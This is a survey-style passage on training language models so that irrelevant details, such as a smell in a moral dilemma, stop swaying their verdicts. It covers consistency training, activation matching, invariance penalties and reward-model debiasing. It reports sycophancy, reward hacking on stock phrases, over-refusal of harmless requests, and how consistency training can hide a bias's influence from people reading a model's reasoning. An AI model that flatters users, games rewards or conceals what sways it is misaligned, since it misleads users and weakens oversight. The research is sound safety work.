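### Training on the model's own clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, use the model's own clean answer as that target. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training or BCT, has four steps:

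1. Run the original model on the clean version and keep its whole answer $y$, including any reasoning.
2. Add a distractor that has no systematic connection with the right answer. In Chua and colleagues' data, the user suggests an option chosen at random. The suggestion is sometimes correct, so the model can't do well by contradicting the user.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce $y$ on the altered version, with the ordinary loss summed over the answer's tokens:

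$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

4. Mix in general instructions, again with the original model's answers, to preserve its other abilities. These made up half of Chua and colleagues' examples.

In practice, this is augmentation with the model as the labeller. Averaging over many sampled answers shows its connection with the general form. In the ladder story, the model answers "wrong" in 80% of the clean samples. The average loss on the altered version starts at 0.576 and reaches its minimum of 0.500 when the altered probability is also 0.80. A BCT loss that levels off well above zero is therefore not a sign of failure.

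The way targets are sampled matters for close moral judgments. With one sample per dilemma, the training set has a one-in-five chance of containing "not wrong" as the target for Maya. If designers always take the most likely answer, the target is always "wrong", and training pushes the altered probability past 0.80 towards 1. Drawing several samples per dilemma avoids both problems.

The clean answer also never mentions the bins, so BCT trains the model not to mention them. If the smell still sways some verdicts after training, a person reading the model's reasoning is less likely to notice. When Chua and colleagues checked biased answers by hand, GPT-3.5 had acknowledged the user's suggestion in only 4% of them before training, and in none afterwards.

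### Taking the target from a majority of versions

BCT needs a prompt without the irrelevant feature. Chua and colleagues point out that no such prompt exists for option order, since every list of options has some order. Flip-Flop Consistency, a method by Hejabi and colleagues, instead treats all versions of the prompt equally and uses the most common answer as the label.

Each version votes for its most probable label. If no label gets more than half of the votes, the training program skips the dilemma. Otherwise, the loss is

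$$L = \lambda \, \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} -\log p(c \mid x_v) \;+\; \beta\,\text{JS}(T) \;+\; w\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{KL}(q_s \,\|\, \bar{q}_T)$$

Here $c$ is the majority label, $V$ is the number of versions and $q_s$ is the model's output distribution on version $s$. The group $T$ contains the versions in which $c$ has the largest lead over the next most likely label, $\bar{q}_T$ is the average of their output distributions, and $S$ contains the other versions. The first term trains the model to give the majority label on every version. The second makes its outputs on the versions in $T$ agree with one another, and the third pulls its outputs on $S$ towards those on $T$, with a weight $w$ that grows with the gap between the groups. If the model confidently gives the same label on every version, $T$ includes all of them and the third term disappears.

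Suppose five wordings of the ladder question give "wrong" probabilities of 0.85, 0.80, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40. Four of them are above 0.5, so the majority answer is "wrong". If $T$ contains the two highest, the third term pulls the others towards 0.825. An older method, swarm distillation, effectively pulls all five towards their average, 0.644.

Hejabi and colleagues compared the two on 11 language tasks, none of them moral, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Swarm distillation slightly lowered the agreement between wordings. Flip-Flop raised it from 66.9% to 78.5% on average, so the flip rate between two randomly chosen wordings fell from about 33% to 21.5%. Most of the benefit came from the majority label, since the first term alone did equally well on agreement and the other two added only about half a point to a measure of accuracy. The researchers also checked whether the model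 had started to treat all inputs alike. On four tasks about the relation between two sentences, its internal states for different labels stayed at least as far apart as before.

The majority label is a less suitable target for moral dilemmas, because the first term pushes its probability towards 1 for every version. The method also needs at least three versions of each dilemma. It can't use a matched pair whose verdict flips, because the vote is tied, and those are the pairs that most need training.

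### Matching activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The numbers at any of these stages are called activations. If an irrelevant detail, such as a smell, didn't affect the activations that the verdict depends on, it couldn't change the verdict.

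Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this idea before training anything. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, exam questions with prompts that suggested a wrong answer. As the model read each prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the intervention. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the suggestion affects the answer through many layers.

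Nobody can overwrite activations for a real user, because there is no clean version to copy from. Activation consistency training, or ACT, trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Let $h_\theta(x, t, l)$ be the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $l$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \text{average over } t, l \text{ of } \big\| h_\theta(x', t, l) - h_{\theta_0}(x, t, l) \big\|^2$$

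where $t$ runs over the tokens that the two versions share. The training program runs both versions, lines up the shared tokens, computes the squared differences and adjusts the weights to shrink them. It uses only the prompts, and never an answer.

Gautam and colleagues added two variants that match other parts of the layer. MLP consistency training compares the activations inside each MLP with and without the distractor, using one minus their cosine similarity. The researchers trained only the attention matrices, leaving the MLP weights unchanged, so the model had to learn to pass each MLP the same information in both cases.

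Attention consistency training compares each head's attention weights on the clean and altered versions of the input. For every token, a head's weights over that token and the earlier ones sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and altered distributions, averaged over heads, tokens and layers. For example, the smell sentence's tokens can be treated as having zero weight in the clean version. If a head then puts 10% of its weight on that sentence in the altered version and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, the divergence is about 0.036 nats.

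### Which parts of the ladder story can be aligned

BCT needs no token alignment, since it uses the altered version only as a prompt for the clean answer. The activation-level methods must decide which tokens in the two versions correspond. Irpan and colleagues match only the longest identical ending of the two prompts. In early experiments, training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. Gautam and colleagues find the shared text by its character positions, so they can also match passages on both sides of an insertion.

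Only shared tokens after the insertion give a training signal, though. A token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activations of tokens before the mention of the smell are initially the same in both versions. The table applies this to several changes to the ladder story.

| Change to the clean version | Shared tokens after the change | Use for matching activations |
|---|---|---|
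| A smell before the story | The whole story and the question | Good |
| A smell halfway through the story | The second half and the question | Good |
| "I think she was wrong" after the question | Only the markers that close the prompt | Limited, though the model produces its verdict from the last of them |
| Maya tells the story herself | Scattered words and the answer options | Poor, because pronouns change throughout |
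| The answer options in reverse order | Whatever follows the options | Harmful |

The last row is harmful because A can stand for "wrong" in one version and "not wrong" in the other, so identical final activations produce the same letter but opposite verdicts. BCT can handle this if the designers change the letter in the target to match the new order, but they must still choose which order the target verdict comes from.

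Tokens can still be aligned when a long distractor comes before the dilemma. Suppose the distractor is a 150-token anecdote and the dilemma is 40 tokens long, much like in Shaw and colleagues' prompts. All 40 dilemma tokens have clean counterparts, but the anecdote's tokens don't. The loss therefore doesn't constrain the anecdote's activations, and later tokens can still attend to them. This matters little for a one-letter verdict, which the model produces from the last token of the prompt. But if the model reasons for several paragraphs first, every token it writes can attend to the anecdote, even when the dilemma's activations match their clean counterparts. Irpan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why overwriting the prompt's activations didn't remove all of the sycophancy.

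Trying to match text that has no clean counterpart can make behaviour worse. Gautam and colleagues studied conversations in which a user repeatedly rejects Gemma-3-27B's answers until its replies sound distressed. The clean version contained only the original question, while the altered text they matched averaged 612 tokens and included replies and rejections. After 20 turns on everyday requests, all three activation-level methods had raised the rate of distressed replies from 62% to between 85% and 90%, while BCT had reduced it to zero. When an anecdote precedes a dilemma, designers should therefore match only the dilemma's tokens.

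### Choosing the loss weight

Good values for the weight $\lambda$ on a consistency loss differ by orders of magnitude between methods. Irpan and colleagues used 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, and warn that even small activation gradients can change behaviour a lot. Gautam and colleagues tried several losses on attention, and found that squared-error losses reached the hundreds while Jensen–Shannon losses stayed near 0.01.

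Scale may also explain an odd result in their tests of MLP consistency training. Cosine distance reduced sycophancy by 87%, but squared error between vectors scaled to length 1 reduced it by only 33%. Gautam and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the loss of information about length. But cosine distance also ignores length, and for vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance. The two losses therefore have the same aim, and the difference in results may come largely from how heavily each loss counted in training.

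In the ladder example, a weight that is too high could cause three problems even while the gap between the versions shrinks. The clean verdict may drift away from 0.80. The fixed target doesn't prevent this, because it comes from the model's old weights and the loss doesn't train the new model to keep its old verdict on the clean version. Adding clean prompts with their original answers to the training set would help. The verdict may also stop changing when the neighbour already knew about the broken rung, which means the model now ignores additions in general. Finally, the model may get worse at unrelated tasks or write garbled text. If the weight is too low, none of these problems appear, but the smell still changes the verdict.

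Terms that preserve general abilities can also be too strong. Gautam and colleagues alternated attention consistency training with a loss that kept the model close to its original behaviour on general text. With a high proportion of this second loss, sycophancy fell by 56% instead of 99%. Designers can try weights that differ by factors of ten and, for each weight, plot the gap between versions alongside the clean verdict and the verdict for the informed neighbour.

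### Results on sycophancy

The main tests of these methods used factual multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. None of these studies trained models on moral verdicts or on smells.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, on 10,000 prompts and tested it on other sets of questions. Before training, a user's suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. BCT reduced this to 3 points. A control that fine-tuned the model on its own answers to clean prompts reduced it only to 16 points, so most of the improvement came from pairing altered prompts with clean answers. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell to 61.1% in the control. A more worrying side effect is that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, which suggests it had become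 a little too ready to disregard what users write.

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on five models from 2024 and 2025. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of exam questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on the same questions without that suggestion. "Old answers" means ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, here the model's answer to the clean prompt and its answer to the altered prompt.

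| Model | Untrained | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
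| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

The margins of error are about one point, so BCT and ACT performed about equally well on the Gemma models. Both added roughly 10 points or more. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, BCT added 3 points and ACT made no clear difference. Training on targets from the older model lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to generate the targets with the model being trained.

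A model that had partly learned to contradict the user would also score well on this test, because the user always prefers an incorrect answer in both the test prompts and the training prompts that Irpan and colleagues describe. Chua and colleagues' random suggestions are safer for training on moral verdicts.

Gautam and colleagues' results favour the activation-level methods much more strongly. They trained five models on 4,000 prompts that each included a user's suggestion, and measured how many percentage points more often a model picked a wrong answer when the user had suggested it.

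| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The activation-level methods almost eliminated the effect, while BCT did little for most models. That conflicts with both earlier studies, and the most likely explanation is too little training. Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters for a single pass through the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method separately, and Chua and colleagues used more than twice as many prompts. BCT plausibly needs more examples because it trains only on the tokens of an answer, while an activation loss supplies thousands of target numbers for every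 shared token.

The same models did much worse on a test closer to moral judgment, which asks for opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. A model that ignored the user's views would side with them 50% of the time, but the untrained models did so 90% of the time on average. ACT reduced this to 80%, the attention and MLP variants to 84%, and BCT to 78%. BCT's average depends on one model, Gemma-3-27B, which dropped from 92% to 46%, while the other four averaged 88%. A loss that almost removes the effect of "I think it's B" on an exam question may therefore leave a model likely to adopt a user's opinion where there is no agreed answer.

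Gautam and colleagues found little damage to general abilities, with accuracy on clean exam questions changing by at most 1.6 points in any model. They also tested arithmetic, common sense and truthfulness, but each Gemma model's average is the same to three decimal places before training and after every method. Such a match would be very unlikely on 1,500 questions, so this check deserves little weight for those two models.

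Both teams also tested the methods on disguised harmful requests. In Irpan and colleagues' tests, BCT generally made models refuse more of these than ACT did, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

### A shared pathway and what it means for the choice

The two kinds of loss seem to change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its answers became more consistent, but its activations for the two versions of a prompt moved further apart. Training with ACT brought the activations closer together but did little to reduce the BCT loss.

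Gautam and colleagues looked for the reason in the same model. For each method, they averaged the change that training had made to the activations over 300 prompts, which gives a direction in activation space. In the middle layers, the directions for ACT and its two variants were similar, with cosines of about 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. BCT's direction was unrelated to theirs in those layers and partly opposite in a deeper one. Adding any of the four directions to the original model's activations changed its answers, and cancelling the resulting change in the residual stream removed almost all of the effect. All four methods therefore work through the residual stream, but ACT and its variants change it in a similar way, while BCT changes it differently.

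The common change is quite concentrated. Copying an activation-trained (ACT) model's activations from a single layer into the original model corrected 78% of the answers where the original model had adopted the wrong suggestion and the ACT model had not.

The evidence about BCT is weaker. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, BCT did not reduce this model's sycophancy on exam questions, so its separate direction may reflect unsuccessful training. Irpan and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because their BCT run worked.

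The shared pathway suggests that ACT and its variants are close substitutes, so there is little reason to combine them. Gautam and colleagues tried several pairs of activation-level methods, alternating between the two or applying one after the other, and no pair clearly beat the better method alone. Combining ACT with BCT is more promising in theory, but Irpan and colleagues tried it only on harmful requests, where it did no better than BCT alone. They suspect that the BCT term dominated because ACT's weight was tiny.

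The choice between the two kinds depends mostly on the distractor and the form of the answer. Activation matching suits a smell or an anecdote placed before an unchanged dilemma, when the model answers with a letter. BCT suits retellings, reversed options and written reasoning, where few tokens line up or the answer itself can drift. Developers without access to the model's activations can use only BCT, as Chua and colleagues did when they trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

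## Invariance penalties that need no matched pairs

Designers may have thousands of real dilemmas and know which ones mention a bad smell, but have only one version of each. Writing the missing version can be as easy as deleting a sentence about rubbish, but Veitch and colleagues point out that it is difficult to change the sentiment of a whole document automatically. An invariance penalty avoids this problem by comparing groups. During training, it measures how the model's scores on dilemmas with the irrelevant feature differ from its scores on dilemmas without it, and pushes the two sets of scores together.

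Two groups of real dilemmas may deserve different verdicts. If people who write about smelly places also describe worse behaviour, a good judge will condemn them more often. Designers therefore have to work out which differences between the groups the penalty should remove.

### Which independence to impose

Let $X$ be the text of a dilemma, $Y$ its label and $f(X)$ the model's score, here the probability it assigns to "wrong". Let $Z$ be 1 if the text mentions a smell and 0 otherwise. Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy one of two conditions, depending on how the data arose. The marginal condition, $f(X) \perp Z$, requires the scores to have the same distribution whether or not the text mentions a smell. The conditional one, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, requires this only among dilemmas with the same label.

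The choice depends partly on why mentions of smells are correlated with labels in the data. One possible reason is confounding, where something unrecorded influences both. Suppose many stories come from a forum in a city with a rubbish strike, and the forum's members judge harshly. Stories that mention smells will then have more "wrong" labels, whatever their narrators did. Another possibility is selection. If the dataset includes only stories with at least 100 comments, and stories about smells attract that many only when somebody behaved terribly, stories that mention smells will again have more "wrong" labels.

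The choice also depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

| Direction | Source of the association | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The text causes the label | Confounding only | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the label | Selection only, if the parts of the text that the smell doesn't influence are enough to predict the label | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The label causes the text | Confounding, selection or both | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

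If the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, the theorem gives no condition.

Suppose 62 of 100 smelly stories have the label "wrong", and 50 of 100 clean ones do. A model that reproduces every label satisfies the conditional version but violates the marginal one, because its average score is 0.62 for smelly stories and 0.50 for clean ones. To equalise these averages with yes-or-no verdicts, it would have to depart from at least 12 of the 200 labels. Those departures are what the designers want if the extra "wrong" labels came from the harsh forum, but they are mistakes if the smelly stories really do describe worse conduct.

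Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach. They assume that the parts of the text unaffected by $Z$ are also statistically unrelated to it, and when that is false, the penalty discards more information than it should. Fawkes and Evans give a more general condition that can help. An invariant model's scores must be independent of the feature among cases that agree on a suitable set of other variables. Those variables must together account for every non-causal link between the feature and the score. For the smelly stories, designers might compare only stories from the same forum about the same kind of offence, but this works only if they have recorded the right variables.

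### Annotators and narrators

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) offers a simple way to tell whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Whichever came first is usually the cause, provided that somebody produced the other from it. One can check by asking whether changing the text would have changed the label.

When annotators read the ladder story and judge Maya, the text causes the label, since a different story could have led them to a different judgment. If the annotators' labels are also confounded with smells, the marginal penalty is the right one. But suppose Maya decides she did nothing wrong and then writes her account, and the label records her view. Her view shapes what she puts in and leaves out, and editing the account wouldn't change what she believed when she wrote it. In this case the label causes the text, so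 the conditional penalty is the right one.

Posts on r/AmItheAsshole involve both a narrator with a view and readers who vote, so it matters whose judgment the model learns to predict. If the labels are the readers' votes, the text causes the label, whatever the narrator thought. But the narrator's view can still cause a problem, because someone who feels guilty might describe the scene in more detail, including smells, and also admit to more. Mentions of smell would then correlate with morally relevant facts, which makes the marginal penalty too strict.

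Stories written to order have the opposite direction, from label to text, because the writer receives a label such as "wrong" and invents a misdeed to match it. Many label-changing copies are made this way. Eisenstein calls the question of direction "somewhat vexed", because one can often describe the same task either way, and Jin and colleagues note that researchers often pool datasets without regard to direction. Anyone who combines readers' votes with such stories should record where each label came from and apply a separate penalty to each part of the data.

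### Maximum mean discrepancy

To turn either condition into a loss, designers need a number that is zero when two groups of scores have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In its squared form, it is

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \max_{h} \big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[h(s)]\big)^2$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, $s$ is a score and $h$ ranges over a chosen family of functions. In the simplest case, the only function is $h(s) = s$, and the formula compares the average scores. Averages of 0.62 with smells and 0.50 without give $(0.62 - 0.50)^2 = 0.0144$.

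Equal averages can hide large differences. Suppose that every smelly story scores 0.5, while half of the clean ones score 0.2 and half 0.8. The averages match, but the smell has made the model undecided about everything. A richer family of functions detects this. The usual choice relies on a kernel $k$, a measure of how similar two scores are, and the maximum then has a simple form:

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t, t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s, t)]$$

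Here $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $t$ and $t'$ from $Q$. With the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/(2w^2)}$ and width $w = 0.3$, the example gives $1 + 0.568 - 1.213 \approx 0.355$.

The marginal penalty compares all smelly stories with all clean ones, and the conditional penalty makes the comparison once for each label:

$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

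$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times one of these.

The training program estimates the penalty separately on each batch, so small batches make the estimate noisy. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a batch with 16 smelly and 16 clean stories will show a squared gap of about 0.011 by chance, almost as much as the 0.0144 above. In a batch of 1,024, the size that Veitch and colleagues used, chance contributes only about 0.0004. The conditional penalty needs even larger batches because it splits each one into four groups. Pairwise losses have less of this noise because each comparison holds the dilemma fixed.

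Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, so that the suffix helped predict the star rating. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label causes the text. The researchers then swapped the suffixes and measured how often the model's prediction changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of it damaged accuracy.

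Using the wrong penalty can also be worse than using none. In another experiment, the model had to tell from a review whether the product was clothing, and the irrelevant feature was whether the reviewer liked it. The label again causes the text, because the type of product shapes the review. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than ordinary training did. Even the right penalty can be too strong. On a task about the relation between two sentences, a strong conditional penalty produced a model that gave the same answer to every input.

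### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

Suppose a model gives the clean ladder story a score of 0.7 and a clean story about a broken promise a score of 0.4. Adding a smell lowers the ladder story to 0.4 and raises the promise story to 0.7. If the two kinds of story are equally common both with and without smells, half the scores in each group are 0.4 and half are 0.7. The distributions match, so the marginal penalty is zero for any kernel, even though each story's score has changed by 0.3 and crossed 0.5.

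The conditional penalty is also zero if both stories are labeled "wrong". If the broken promise is labeled "not wrong", the average score changes by 0.3 within each label, and the penalty on averages is $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. The conditional penalty can therefore detect a swap between dilemmas only if they have different labels.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts a general limit on how often a model's verdicts would differ between the two versions of a case. Their simplest example has only two possible answers. If a model answers "wrong" to half of the smelly stories and half of the clean ones, the smell might change none of the verdicts or all of them. If it answers "wrong" to 80% of each group, the smell could change anywhere from 0 to 40% of the verdicts, because up to a fifth could change in each direction.

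The penalties reduced sensitivity in Veitch and colleagues' experiments, so the worst case is not typical. They work best when a feature pushes most verdicts the same way. Gemma-3-4B is a good candidate, since Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant stories moved nearly all its judgments of other people's conduct towards "wrong". A distractor that makes some verdicts harsher and others milder could keep most of its influence. Designers who train without matched pairs therefore still need some for testing.

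### Training on several environments

Invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses differences between data sources, so nobody has to label the irrelevant feature. It assumes that the training data come from several environments, such as different forums, and looks for features of the text for which the same predictor works best in every environment.

The method splits the model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a final classifier $\beta$ that turns them into a verdict. In the practical version, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) present it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, training minimises

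$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi, \beta) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{\beta} R^e(\Phi, \beta)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The gradient term measures how much that environment would gain from a small adjustment to the classifier. If one classifier is already the best for every environment, the term is zero.

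For example, in a forum where smells correlate with "wrong", the earlier linear model's best weights on knowledge and smell are both 1/3, as before. In a forum where smells correlate equally strongly with "not wrong", the best weight on smell becomes −1/3. No single classifier that uses smell is best in both forums, but if the model drops smell, the best weight on knowledge is 1/2 in both. If 90% of the stories come from the first forum, ordinary training on the pooled data still gives smell a weight of about 0.24, whereas a strong enough invariance penalty removes it whatever the proportions.

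*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) adapts a variant of this method to language models. The variant has no penalty term. Each environment has its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared body, and the model averages the heads' scores to make a prediction. Training alternates between environments, and each batch of text updates only the shared body and the head of the environment it came from.

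In one experiment, Peyrard and colleagues swapped the gendered words in part of a text collection and measured how strongly the model preferred "he" or "she" where the context allowed either. Ordinary training needed roughly equal amounts of original and swapped text to remove most of this preference, but the environment method did as well with a tenth as much swapped text. It also slightly improved the prediction of text from unfamiliar sources. For the small model distilBERT, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 31.5 to 30.3. They tested only two small models and warn that large ones may behave differently.

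Later theoretical work found limits to the method. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, it finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than dimensions along which the irrelevant features vary, and otherwise relies on irrelevant features. With ten such dimensions, it would need at least eleven forums. In the non-linear case, they constructed a predictor that looks almost ideal on the training environments but behaves like an ordinary model when the test environment is different enough. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems. It can also do worse than ordinary training in new environments, and it is extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

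The method discards any feature whose connection with the verdict changes between environments, but if Dancy's holism is right, genuine moral reasons change in this way too. Keeping a secret might count in someone's favour on a forum about friendship and against them on one about business partners. Unless the model learns a richer feature, such as "kept a secret from someone who was owed the information", training could teach it to ignore secrecy. Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of environments determines which correlations count as spurious. Designers who use this method therefore still decide which features are relevant, but less visibly than if they listed them.

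### Penalties on reward models

When a model gives its verdict in several sentences, there is no single probability to penalise. A reward model does provide one number for each response. It usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, added an MMD penalty to this training:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

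Here $r$ is the reward, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The researchers sorted the examples into bins by the irrelevant feature, such as one bin for each range of lengths, and $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. Their conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. They then used each reward model to train Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model, with reinforcement learning. The table shows some results for the final models.

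| Measure | No penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained "Yes, you are right." | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |
| Bias from mentions of price in Yelp reviews (0 is best) | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on film reviews that mention music | 73.98% | 88.35% | 55.73% |

The first row comes from an artificial dataset in which the researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The drop to 19.78% is large, but the measure is lenient, because a prompt stops counting as soon as one of its 50 answers lacks the phrase. The users in the prompt template also suggest the correct answer, so agreeing with them is right. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, which is a much weaker result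 than showing that a model stops endorsing users' mistakes.

The discrimination test is the closest to moral judgment. The model makes decisions about people who differ in age, race and gender, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Both penalties lowered the overall score, but the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender in the questions that test for implicit bias from 0.181 to 0.264. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

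On the film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias caused by mentions of music from 13.49 to 2.86, but it also lowered accuracy to 56%. With only two possible labels, that is close to guessing, and a model that guesses has little bias of any kind.

Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between the two penalties for future work, but their results roughly follow Veitch and colleagues' theorem. In the artificial dataset, the researchers added the phrase after they knew which response was preferred. Reviewers likewise have an opinion before they write. In both cases the label comes first, which calls for the conditional penalty. That penalty left less bias in the artificial data and in eight of the nine review tests. The discrimination experiment used preferences from people who had read the responses, and the marginal penalty did better overall. Three kinds of data are too few to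 confirm the theorem, but they are a reason to check the causal direction between label and text before choosing a penalty.

The marginal penalty can also miss an irrelevant feature's effect on moral verdicts when the feature is in the prompt. Suppose the reward for answering "wrong" to the clean ladder story is 2, the reward for "not wrong" is 1, and the smell reverses these rewards. Each version has one reward of 1 and one of 2, so the penalty is zero, but training on these rewards would teach the model to give the two versions opposite verdicts. Designers could instead apply the penalty to the reward for "wrong" minus the reward for "not wrong", which changes from 1 to −1. This helps only if the smell shifts that difference in the same direction for most dilemmas.

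### Newer methods for reward models

Wang and colleagues' penalty requires a label for each irrelevant feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second small network, the adversary, is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. A further loss term keeps most of the original information in the two parts combined.

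The researchers compared this method with an MMD penalty on data where the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:" appeared mostly on preferred responses. On altered test data from the same source, an ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 59.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for a model with the MMD penalty and 70.6% for one trained with the new method. On other datasets, the figures were 53.9%, 57.9% and 61.2%. The new method's rewards for mathematical answers also varied less with length.

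It isn't clear why the method works so well. The opening phrase predicts preferences in the training data, and the adversary pushes predictive information out of the non-causal part. That step doesn't keep the phrase out of the causal part, which determines the reward. The adversary does help, since removing it lowered accuracy on the same-source test to 67.3%. But designers who want verdicts to ignore smells can't assume that information about a smell will end up in the non-causal part, especially if smells predict the labels.

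*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link between the reward and what the prompt asked for, instead of weakening the reward's other links. Its method scores how well a response matches the prompt's intent, and raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a standard benchmark by 3.6%. This should help against padding and flattery in responses, but it is less promising for the ladder story, where the smell is part of the prompt.

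Designers can also adjust a finished reward model. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with features such as length or the number of exclamation marks. They fixed these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The effect on the reward models was small. On pairs where the shorter response was better, one model's accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.12%. However, subtracting points made the model worse on pairs where the longer response was better, and the neuron method did not.

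*BiasReducer* (2026) learns separate internal dimensions for attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence from natural differences between responses. It again uses deliberately altered text, but only to establish which direction along each dimension corresponds to, for instance, "longer". Because rewriting can leave its own traces, a further loss term captures the changes that all the rewrites share, so that the method doesn't count them as one of the named attributes.

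## Preference and reward training across matched pairs

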